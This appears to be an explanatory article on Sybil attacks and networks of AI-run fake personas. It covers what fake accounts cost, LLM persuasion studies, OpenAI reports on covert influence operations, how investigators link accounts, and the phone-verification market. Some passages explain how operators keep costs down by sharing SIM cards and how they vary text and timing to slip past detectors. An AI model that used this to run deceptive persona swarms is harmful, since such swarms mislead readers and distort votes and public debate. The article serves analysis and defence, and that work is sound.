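# Sybil resistance when persuasive AI agents are nearly free to run

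## Sybil attacks and what a fake identity costs

In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation, the operator, tries to gain influence over an online system by posing as many independent participants. The operator controls multiple identities (accounts, network addresses, cryptographic keys), and the system counts each as a separate person. The term dates from 2002 and alludes to *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Any system that works by counting participants is vulnerable, including polls, product ratings, comment threads, and peer-to-peer networks that store several copies of a file on strangers' machines.

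If 100 people vote on a proposal, with 79 against and 21 in favour, it fails. If one operator then registers 60 more accounts and votes in favour with all of them, the proposal passes by 81 to 79. The operator holds only 37.5% of the 160 votes, but a bloc that always votes together only has to exceed the margin between the honest voters on each side. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, against N honest voters, controlling a share τ of the total vote takes τN/(1 − τ) fake identities, rounded up. With 100 honest voters, a quarter of the vote takes 34 fakes, half takes 100 and nine tenths takes 900. The number grows in proportion to the honest electorate, so if each identity costs something, a small forum is much easier to capture than a large one.

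### Why no system can simply rule the attack out

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur, showed why it is so hard to enforce the obvious remedy of admitting each participant only once. A system can learn about a newcomer from three sources: a trusted authority, its own tests, and participants it has already accepted. Douceur examined what the other two could achieve without a trusted authority.

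Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as each solving a hard computing puzzle within the same few seconds. A machine ten times as powerful as the weakest one used by an honest participant can solve ten puzzles in that time and pass as ten participants. Testing newcomers one after another is even weaker, because a single machine can solve one puzzle after another and present an unlimited number of identities.

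Vouching doesn't prevent fake identities either. If a system accepts anyone whom q existing members vouch for, q colluding members can add as many fake identities as they like. Even one weak attacker can get several identities accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times, because the attacker can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 100 honest members and q set at five, the attacker can get 20.

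Douceur showed that a system without an authority would be safe from Sybil attacks only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all identities at the same moment, and each identity needed more vouchers than there were bad participants in the whole system. He judged that no large system could meet these conditions. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) still builds on this result.

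Relying on a trusted authority to certify identities is harder than it sounds. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* (Levine, Shields and Margolin, 2006) agrees that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, but points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, this takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive at scale, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen certificates. Many systems depend on an authority implicitly. One of Douceur's examples is a storage network that identified its machines by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organizations that assign those addresses. A website that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies in the same way.

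Most services can only try to make the attack cost more than it is worth. In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine (2008) describe a critical value for each application and goal. The attack is worthwhile only if the ratio of the goal's value to the cost of an identity exceeds that critical value. They proposed a recurring fee, which an operator must keep paying for every identity it keeps.

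### The cost of one identity

The cost of a fake identity has three parts. The entry price, E, is what it takes to get the identity admitted, for example a verified phone number. Upkeep, u, is the daily cost of keeping it active and believable. The third part is replacement. If the detection rate, d, is the chance per day that the service finds and removes a fake, then an operator who wants one working identity for T days should expect about d × T removals, and has to pay the entry price again after each. Altogether:

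cost of one identity = E + (u × T) + (d × T × E)

The attack is profitable when each identity is worth more to the operator than the combined cost of its entry, replacement and upkeep. If entry costs $1 and the detection rate is 2% a day, the operator can expect to make 0.6 replacements per identity over a month, which brings the cost to $1.60 before upkeep.

This is a simplification in at least two respects. Removals are rarely independent, since one discovered account often leads to others that share its phone number, address or habits, and an operator can lose a whole set in a day. The entry price may also be lower than the defender believes, because one resource can serve several identities, which Maleki and colleagues call identity amortization. If a phone number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has a further cost c, then an account costs K/m + c rather than the K +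 c the defender expected. Using phone-verification prices from 2013 and 2014, Maleki and colleagues calculate that the defender's figure was 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. More generally, a scarce resource can be a poor basis for counting people. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) had already proved in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* that if an operator can divide a resource, reuse it over time and move it between identities, and its influence is additive, then the cost of influence can grow more slowly than the number of identities that influence represents.

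### Four families of defence

Services have found four main ways to push this sum up.

Reputation systems give weight to identities with a good record, such as ratings from past trades, upvotes or a history of payments. This makes a fake identity more work to maintain, because somebody has to do the trading or write the posts that earn the record, and harder to replace, because a banned account loses its record. But reputation systems are weak on their own, and Prost reports two older results that illustrate this. Friedman and Resnick showed that where new names are easy to get, a community has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones, unless it gives people free names that they cannot replace. Cheng and Friedman proved that fake identities can manipulate any symmetric reputation score, meaning one that treats all participants alike and has no trusted starting point. Some asymmetric scores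 can resist this manipulation.

Account-age rules withhold rights such as posting or voting until an account has existed for some time. During the wait, the operator pays for upkeep and gets nothing back, and each replacement account has to wait again. The wait costs the daily upkeep multiplied by the number of days, so as upkeep approaches zero, only the delay remains.

A proof-of-personhood scheme gives each human at most one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. This raises the entry price of additional identities, because for each one the operator has to find another human willing to lend or sell a credential and pay whatever that person asks.

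Bot allowlists are lists of automated clients that a site recognises and admits. The operator declares that its client is a program and establishes an identity for it with the site or whoever keeps the list. This also makes entry harder, and it makes replacement harder because an operator whose client is removed for misconduct has to establish an identity again.

AI agents make fake identities cheaper to maintain, because upkeep is mostly labour: reading threads, writing replies, staying in character and logging in every day. They also make it cheaper to rebuild a record when an identity has to be replaced. Reputation and account age are therefore the two families of defence most directly exposed.

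### A month of upkeep, by a worker and by a model

How much the cost of maintaining a fake account has fallen depends on the assumptions about the account. For example, an account might post ten comments a day for 30 days, or 300 in all.

Only a few wages for this work have leaked. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) cites a Russian reporter who applied for a job at an operation called Cyber Front Z in 2022. It offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift, or about 20 to 25 an hour, which works out to 6 to 14 cents a comment. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a paper on persuasion by language models, cites a higher figure of $660 a month for 100 comments a day, from the monitoring company NewsGuard. A worker at that pace could run ten accounts like ours, at $66 a month each.

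Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written in September, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10. Musser puts a short post at about 40 tokens, but an agent also has to read the thread and enough of its own history to stay consistent. The table covers two cases. In the first, an agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 per comment. In the second, it reads and writes ten times as many because it works inefficiently through a web browser.

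| Who runs the account | Cost for 300 comments |
|---|---|
| Worker at Cyber Front Z rates | $17–42 |
| Worker at the rate NewsGuard reported | $66 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $7.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, ten times the tokens | $3.75 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ten times the tokens | $75 |

Under the first set of assumptions, Luna costs about 1/175 as much as the worker paid $66. *Tailored Truths* reports a similar ratio, 1/147, for one of its own set-ups against the same wage, counting one debate as three comments. But agents are not always nearly free. In the last row, a wasteful agent on a mid-priced model costs more than a badly paid human.

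The table also leaves out supervision, which used to cost more than the model. In 2023, Musser estimated that the model cost a fraction of a cent per post, but that a propagandist could still save at most about 70% on content, because in most campaigns a human would have to review each output before posting it. An hour of the $660 worker's time costs about $3.80, ten times Luna's bill for the month. Agents good enough to run without a reviewer therefore save more money than cheaper tokens do.

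With these figures, the $1 entry price and the 2% detection rate, a worker-run account costs $67.60 for the month and a Luna-run account costs $1.98. The 60 accounts in the opening example would cost about $4,060 with workers and $119 with Luna, so a vote worth $1,000 to the operator is no longer safe. For the defender, doubling the detection rate adds 60 cents to the cost of either kind of account, which is less than 1% of the worker-run total but 30% of the Luna-run total.

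### Model prices are falling, and entry prices need not follow

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost falls 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is steepest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

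Other measures of the decline in prices differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index adjusted for model quality and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task had stopped falling because newer reasoning models use many more tokens.

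For fake accounts, the Epoch figure is probably the better guide, because an operator needs a fixed level of skill, enough to write a plausible comment, and can switch to whichever model supplies it most cheaply. If better detectors raise that level, so that a believable account needs a stronger model that thinks for longer, Zhu's cost per task becomes the better guide. None of the five benchmarks measures whether a persona is believable.

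Further price cuts would do little for an operator who already pays 38 cents a month. A 13-fold drop would save 35 cents, but entry and replacement would still cost $1.60. A dollar may be too high an estimate for a weak defence. Maleki and colleagues quote recent averages of 26 cents for a US phone verification and 10 cents for a British one. At 26 cents, the monthly total is about 79 cents, and entry and replacement still make up half of it.

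Entry prices need not follow the price of computing. Some hurdles, such as picture puzzles or written applications, require labour, and those get cheaper to pass as models improve. A model cannot produce a phone number, an internet address or a person's single enrolment in a registry, and the prices of these depend on supply and on the rules. The anonymity network Tor, for example, limits how many relays (the volunteer servers that pass traffic along) may share one internet address. In 2023 its directory authorities raised the limit from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that this cut the cost of controlling a quarter of one class of relays by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay.

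A service can also raise its entry price, but honest newcomers then pay the full price for one account, while an operator may spread the cost of one phone number over five.

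## Networks of AI-run personas

An operator who can maintain a believable account for about $2 a month can run a thousand of them for about $2,000 a month. If those accounts have lasting characters and all work towards the operator's aim, they form a persona network. The operator can use such a network to rig a vote, and also to influence readers who base their opinions on what other people seem to think.

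*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes an advanced form of persona network called a malicious AI swarm. The definition has five parts. The agents keep the same identities and remember what they have done. They coordinate towards shared objectives but vary their tone and content. They adapt in real time to people's responses and to cues from the platform, such as which posts its ranking system promotes. They need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

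Earlier campaigns relied on repetition. People scheduled posts by hand and accounts followed rigid scripts, in the hope of raising the counts that ranking algorithms reward. AI-run accounts in a swarm could use memory to stay consistent with their past posts, so they would look credible to someone checking their history. They could also vary their wording so that a search for copied text would miss them. The operator could try many versions of a message and keep the ones that work, with little human review.

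### How a false consensus would form

Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that first map who talks to whom, identify communities and learn what each one believes. The agents then plant a claim in several communities that rarely agree, adapting it to each group's slang and concerns. Other personas like and endorse the claim, so a reader sees what looks like support from unconnected people on different sides. Schroeder and colleagues expect readers to be swayed more by their peers' opinions than by evidence. Some readers will repeat the claim themselves, so real people will spread it too.

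A network of AI-run personas works by faking independence. Suppose a reader is undecided about a claim and thinks a typical commenter is right 60% of the time. One endorsement should raise the reader's confidence to 60%. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five should raise them to 7.6 to 1, or 88% confidence. If one operator wrote all five, they carry no more information than one, so the reader's confidence should be only 60%.

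Much of the article is forecast. Schroeder and colleagues report no new experiment, and they present the harms as conditional possibilities. They document only deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda". That network duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few humans visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data. The article contains no example of a live swarm with all five features, or of a false consensus that one produced.

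Its main historical case, a large 2016 Twitter campaign that the Russian state-backed Internet Research Agency ran with human staff, even suggests the opposite. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI can remove the limits of human labour that made it expensive, slow to act and slow to learn. Whether they are right depends on how well models persuade, whether many accounts persuade better than one, and what operators have achieved so far.

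### How well models persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These points measure how much people agreed with the statement, not the percentage who changed sides. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

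A persona on a forum can usually post a comment but not hold a nine-minute conversation. GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which implies effects of about 10 and 7 points. Most of the effect therefore remains without dialogue, at least when people have agreed to read the message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that written messages from models shifted attitudes, including on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

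Tailoring messages by giving the model information about the reader added only 0.43 points on average, though Schroeder and colleagues count tailoring among the strengths of swarms. Training for persuasion could add more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. An operator with such a model does not have to get past a provider's safeguards.

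*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports the other large experiment of 2025, which tested whether models could change voters' support for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. That is roughly four times the measured effect of traditional advertising in 2016 and 2020, and about a third of it persisted a month later. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine.

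Stated voting intentions also shifted, though less in the United States than elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that the probability of choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the probability of choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, a model arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the probability of choosing him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

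Changing someone's attitude rating is easier than getting them to act, and the two effects are largely separate. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two studies, a conversation with a model raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points over a neutral conversation. Across 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A persona network might therefore be better at getting sympathisers to act than at converting opponents.

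All these participants had agreed to take part, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who encounter a hidden persona have not agreed to read its posts, but they are also not on guard against it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A persona that poses as a local parent could avoid this loss of persuasiveness, but the experiments do not show whether that would make up for the lack of a captive audience.

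### Whether many voices add to the effect of one

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 participants discuss two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same in every condition, and only the number of agents changed. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents shifted opinion significantly more than one did. Five agents did not, and more of the participants in that group moved further from the agents' position. Participants mentioned feeling pressure to agree in 3% of cases with one agent, 12% with three and 20% with five.

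However, the larger groups did not make the arguments seem more credible. Song and colleagues suggest that people regard several AI agents as one system repeating itself. A covert network would hide this, and if readers believed they were hearing from five different people, the network might gain the credibility that openly artificial agents lacked.

The kind of question also matters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three agents and varied how many opposed them. On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest, and a single dissenter changed them least. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view. Varied wording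 would therefore help a network persuade readers as well as evade detectors. Staging a change of mind might also make a network more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people became more willing to accept an argument after watching an AI agent accept it, whereas adding agents alone was not enough.

A network may also need to make up a large share of the conversation. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had humans and agents describe the same abstract shape to random partners over 40 rounds. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they helped it settle on a description, with the humans leading. At a third or a half, they disrupted agreement. At three quarters, the group again agreed strongly, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, then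 gave in as it became the norm. These thresholds may not carry over to politics, because people have no political stake in how a shape is described. But they suggest that a network could take over a small forum long before it could dominate a national debate.

A field experiment suggests that a few comments can have a modest effect on how people respond to a post. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed posts from a racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users, either without comments or with two comments that real users had written earlier. Two opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, and clicks to the organisation's website by 15%, or only 34 extra clicks per 100,000 people. Supportive comments had little effect on engagement. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut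 donations to the organisation by 7.2%. If this holds elsewhere, an operator gains more by attacking other people's posts than by praising its own, although the attacks also bring those posts more attention.

Cruder signals have less effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users a $1 award with a short message from an apparent human or an apparent bot. In a sample of 2,442, including an untreated control group, the awards did not make people post more, and awards from apparent bots that said they chose recipients by lottery made them post slightly less. The experiment tested how one award affects its recipient, not how a crowd of likes affects onlookers.

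None of these experiments compared one covert persona with many among unwitting readers, although *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics of covert AI accounts in a discontinued field experiment on Reddit. There is a reasonable case that several personas have more effect than one for small groups and factual claims, but only a weak case that influence keeps growing with every extra account.

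### What OpenAI has found in use

Some of the best evidence about real operations comes from the companies whose models the operators use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers four covert influence operations, including a Chinese effort called "Cyber Special Operations". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The same user also had it edit status reports on a wider set of operations, which OpenAI judged to be "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

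MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes thousands of fake social media accounts and lists reporting dissidents' accounts among the tactics. Mass reporting is a Sybil attack that can work without persuading readers. If a platform counts complaints, each fake account adds another complainant, and the target can lose their account as a result.

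Far fewer accounts are visible in another case from the February report. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces six X posts, each from a different account, that match a batch of comments generated by a single ChatGPT account. The number of accounts, whether six or several thousand, doesn't measure audience, because an operator can own many accounts that almost nobody reads. According to Help Net Security's summary, distribution systems and the reach of the accounts shaped the impact of the cases.

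OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it polish their internal work reports.

These operations use invented characters, share a common aim and are active on more than one platform, as a swarm would be, but they seem to lack the fourth feature, minimal human oversight. The work reports were presumably written for managers, and a resource-intensive operation is not one that agents run almost for free. On this evidence, AI has mostly made existing teams more productive.

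That evidence is biased, though, because OpenAI sees only what passes through its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic had exposed came from the same actor as an earlier one OpenAI had disrupted under the name "A2Z". A network that ran entirely on downloaded models would not appear in any provider's logs. The operations that companies catch are also likely to be the careless ones.

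### Is reach the real limit?

Sceptics can accept that models write persuasively and still doubt that persona networks will matter much, because producing more text does not guarantee more readers. The Internet Research Agency had plenty of content, but most of it reached a small group of users. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the critical bottleneck was whether people would sustain demanding political conversations outside a paid survey. In their 2026 experiments, eight persuasion strategies differed fairly little in how many signatures they produced, which also suggests that getting people to engage at all is harder than choosing what to tell them.

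A rough calculation suggests that an operator would need little money but a lot of voters' time. Suppose a conversation shifts a voter's opinion by 10 points and 40% of that lasts, leaving 4 points. To move the average opinion of a million voters by a tenth of a point, an operator would need 25,000 completed conversations. If the model reads 14,000 tokens and writes 2,800 in each, GPT-6 Luna would cost about $70 at its September prices, assuming that it persuades as well as GPT-4o did. At nine minutes each, the conversations would also take 3,750 hours of voters' attention, which a cheaper model would not help the operator obtain.

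One good reply to this argument is that a persona can reach an audience someone else has built. In Donati and Song's experiment, the comments reached everyone who opened the comment section beneath a post that the researchers had paid to promote. An operator can get a similar benefit without paying for promotion by commenting under a popular post. Persistence may also help. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to stay in a community for long periods and learn from its responses, whereas the experiments measured a single encounter. Some attacks hardly depend on human readers. Fake accounts can swing a close vote or file complaints, and the "Pravda" sites appear to be aimed at web crawlers.

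The sceptical argument is therefore strongest against the fear that AI personas will change minds on a mass scale, because an operator must compete for the attention of millions of people. It is much weaker for a local forum, a petition or a comment section, where few people take part and every account is visible.

### How investigators link accounts

Investigators can find a network even when no single post looks artificial, by looking for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Two unrelated accounts that each post ten comments a day at random times should post within the same minute about twice a month. If both post only during the same four hours of the evening, chance alone produces about 12 matches a month. Sixty matches would be suspicious in either case, but the difference shows why investigators first need a realistic picture of ordinary behaviour. Real protesters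 and football fans also post in bursts about the same event. The number of comparisons matters too, since 60 accounts form 1,770 pairs and a few of those will look odd by chance.

Timing is only one of the signals that investigators can combine.

| Signal | What links the accounts | If each account writes its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Identical or nearly identical posts | Weakens most, though some shared style may remain |
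| Timing | Posts or likes that repeatedly coincide | Holds, unless the operator also varies the schedules |
| Links and images | The same obscure site, picture or quoted post | Holds while the accounts promote the same material |
| Infrastructure | Shared phone numbers, internet addresses or devices | Holds, but usually only the platform can see it |

The six posts on X were an unusually strong text match because OpenAI could compare them with its own record of the model's output. If the operators had requested a separate comment in a distinct voice for each account, outsiders would have had no copied phrases to search for. Schroeder and colleagues expect varied posting rhythms, local slang and realistic profile pictures to defeat older detectors in the same way.

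A detector might pick up similarities among AI-run accounts even if they never copy one another. Before any interaction, the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment described the shape in much more similar terms than the humans did, because they shared the same training. But those agents had no distinct personas to maintain. Many honest people also now write with the help of the same few models, so a shared style would be poor evidence of common control.

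Links and images are harder for an operator to give up, because a campaign usually has something to promote. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted one organisation, the International Burke Institute. But shared material can mislead. While investigating an operation about technology and tariffs, OpenAI noticed that one of the operation's X accounts had posted images that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. Accounts from two separate clusters had quoted the same post by an unrelated user. OpenAI treated the reused images as a hint that the two operations were connected, not as proof, since anyone can copy a public image.

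Better writing affects infrastructure less than any other sign that personas share an operator. A thousand distinct personas still need a thousand admitted accounts, and if the operator saves money by using one phone number for five of them, that number links all five. Keeping the accounts separate means paying for more numbers and addresses.

### The defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose

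Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any defence to prevent swarms altogether. They want to make attacks more complicated, more expensive and easier to discover. They first propose that platforms run detectors continuously on live traffic, subject to public audits. The detectors would look for unusual coordination, so platforms would not have to judge whether posts are true. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest that regulators could have non-compliant platforms removed from app stores or advertising markets. They also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

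Operators will learn to imitate real grassroots movements, so Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors against simulated swarms on artificial social networks. This is sensible, but catching simulated agents only shows that a detector works against behaviour its designers thought of. They also propose optional "AI shields" that let users label or hide posts with a high estimated chance of coming from a swarm. Swarms could target these shields too, by filing false reports against opponents and approving their own posts.

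Other proposals deal with what happens after detection. An international "AI Influence Observatory" would pool evidence from researchers and civil society and publish verified incident reports. Clearly labelled defensive agents could answer a campaign with accurate information, though Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous option because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to deny revenue to content spread by swarms and to discount artificial engagement in their rankings, which would make fake identities less valuable rather than more expensive.

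They consider stronger evidence of who is behind an account among the most promising measures. They mention passkeys (login keys that a user's device stores), cryptographic attestations and reputations that carry over between services. Symbolic subscription fees would work much like the recurring charge that Margolin and Levine proposed in 2008. These measures depend less on recognising machine-written text than the other proposals do, so better machine writing does not directly weaken them.

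Identity checks also burden honest users. Millions of people lack identity documents, biometric checks create privacy risks, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously and asking them to verify again from time to time, in case someone has hijacked their account. Repeated checks could lock out a hijacker but would not stop a real person who passes every check and then hands the account back to an operator.

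## Phone verification and the market for fake accounts

Large online services usually text a code to a new user's phone number and ask them to enter it to register. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that most platforms now require this step. The code proves only that the user can read a message sent to that number. Services treat it as a sign of a separate person because most people have only one or two numbers, and getting another normally means buying a SIM card.

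People can pass phone verification without owning a phone by buying codes from sellers who receive them on their behalf. These sellers run SIM farms, banks of equipment that hold hundreds or thousands of SIM cards. The customer pays for one code and never handles the card, so the seller can use the same number for another customer on another platform. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, Anton Dek explains that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that sellers recover its cost from codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. If a seller sells 50 codes from a $5 card, each code has to cover only 10 cents of the card's cost.

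These businesses advertise openly, and some offer customer support. One seller told The Jerusalem Post that it is a legal company whose customers include software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Such customers may well exist, but a platform cannot tell from a correct code whether it came from one of them or from an operator registering a sixtieth account.

### What a code costs

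Dek and colleagues built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to track the price of these codes every day. They found 17 sellers and examined the ten with the most web traffic. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, they chose sellers that published both prices and stock, preferably without requiring a login, and whose codes were of comparable quality. The index uses four sellers at a time. A script collects the price and the number of codes in stock for each combination of country and platform, and the averages give more weight to combinations with more stock. The index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions when it launched in July 2024.

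Between July 2024 and July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. These two causes are hard to separate by comparing countries, because those with strict registration rules may also have expensive SIM cards for other reasons.

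Prices also vary by platform. Worldwide, a code for X or Instagram averaged 10 cents, while one for Telegram averaged 89 cents and one for WhatsApp $1.02. In December 2025, The Jerusalem Post found a wider gap for American numbers on the index's dashboard, with codes priced at 8 cents for X and about $3 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, another of the study's authors, suggested that codes for messaging apps cost more because those apps vet new accounts more strictly. WhatsApp said it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals, so a working code may not be enough to get an account accepted.

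These are asking prices, and a code doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At a 21% success rate, a verified account costs an average of almost five times the listed price unless the seller refunds failures. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers, which companies sell in bulk for business messaging, are cheap but often carry data that identifies their source, and many platforms have learned to block them. A number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. The index may also understate market prices, because it leaves out the second-largest seller, which charged more and required a login.

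The researchers also examined the price of verification codes for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, or about 11 and 15 cents at the worldwide averages. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a fake local voter needs a local number, whereas a Facebook account registered in one country can post about another country's election unnoticed. The pattern is consistent with demand from influence operations, but prices don't show who the buyers are. Prices would also rise if an app tightened its checks before an election, because codes would be scarcer.

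The published country averages end in July 2025, and Maleki and colleagues were still using them in October 2026. The averages predate a Russian law against registering accounts for third parties, which led sellers to withdraw Russian numbers by September 2025, and a British ban on SIM farms that took effect in autumn 2026.

### One number, many accounts

An operator who buys SIM cards instead of codes can use each number several times on the same platform. This is the identity amortization from the first section, where a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further c. For g accounts, a defender who overlooks sharing expects a bill of g × (K + c). The operator, who has to buy whole cards, pays:

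cost of g accounts = K × (g/m, rounded up) + g × c

Maleki and colleagues apply this to prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues. A code cost 14 cents and verified one account. A SIM card bought in bulk cost 14 to 42 cents, and they assume that it supported five accounts. Each account cost a further 0.57 cents for an email account and a solved picture puzzle. Sixty accounts therefore cost $8.74 with codes, or $2.02 with 12 of the cheapest SIM cards, including $1.68 for the cards.

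The rounding affects what an operator pays to add accounts. Once 12 cards are full, the next account requires a thirteenth and costs 14.57 cents in total. The four accounts after that cost 0.57 cents each, about a twenty-fifth of what the defender expects. An operator with partly used cards can therefore add accounts very cheaply and at short notice, for example just before a vote closes.

Thomas and colleagues found evidence that operators shared numbers: 58% of the abusive accounts shared a phone number with at least four other accounts. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than it cost to verify an account with its own number. Sharing could explain that price, but so could a cheaper source of numbers. The same study found that account prices fell 30–40% while operators were making heavy use of free internet phone numbers, then recovered after Google penalised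 registrations from the providers that operators abused most.

Maleki and colleagues used these prices from 2013 and 2014 because they knew of no newer study that measured code prices, card prices and reuse together. They also repeated the calculation with COTSI's code prices and the old figures for everything else. In this version, a defender who ignores sharing overestimates the operator's costs by a factor of 3.0 to 4.3 in the United States and 1.2 to 3.1 in the United Kingdom. The British factor can be as low as 1.2 because codes there are so cheap that sharing a 42-cent card saves little.

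### Who pays for a stricter rule

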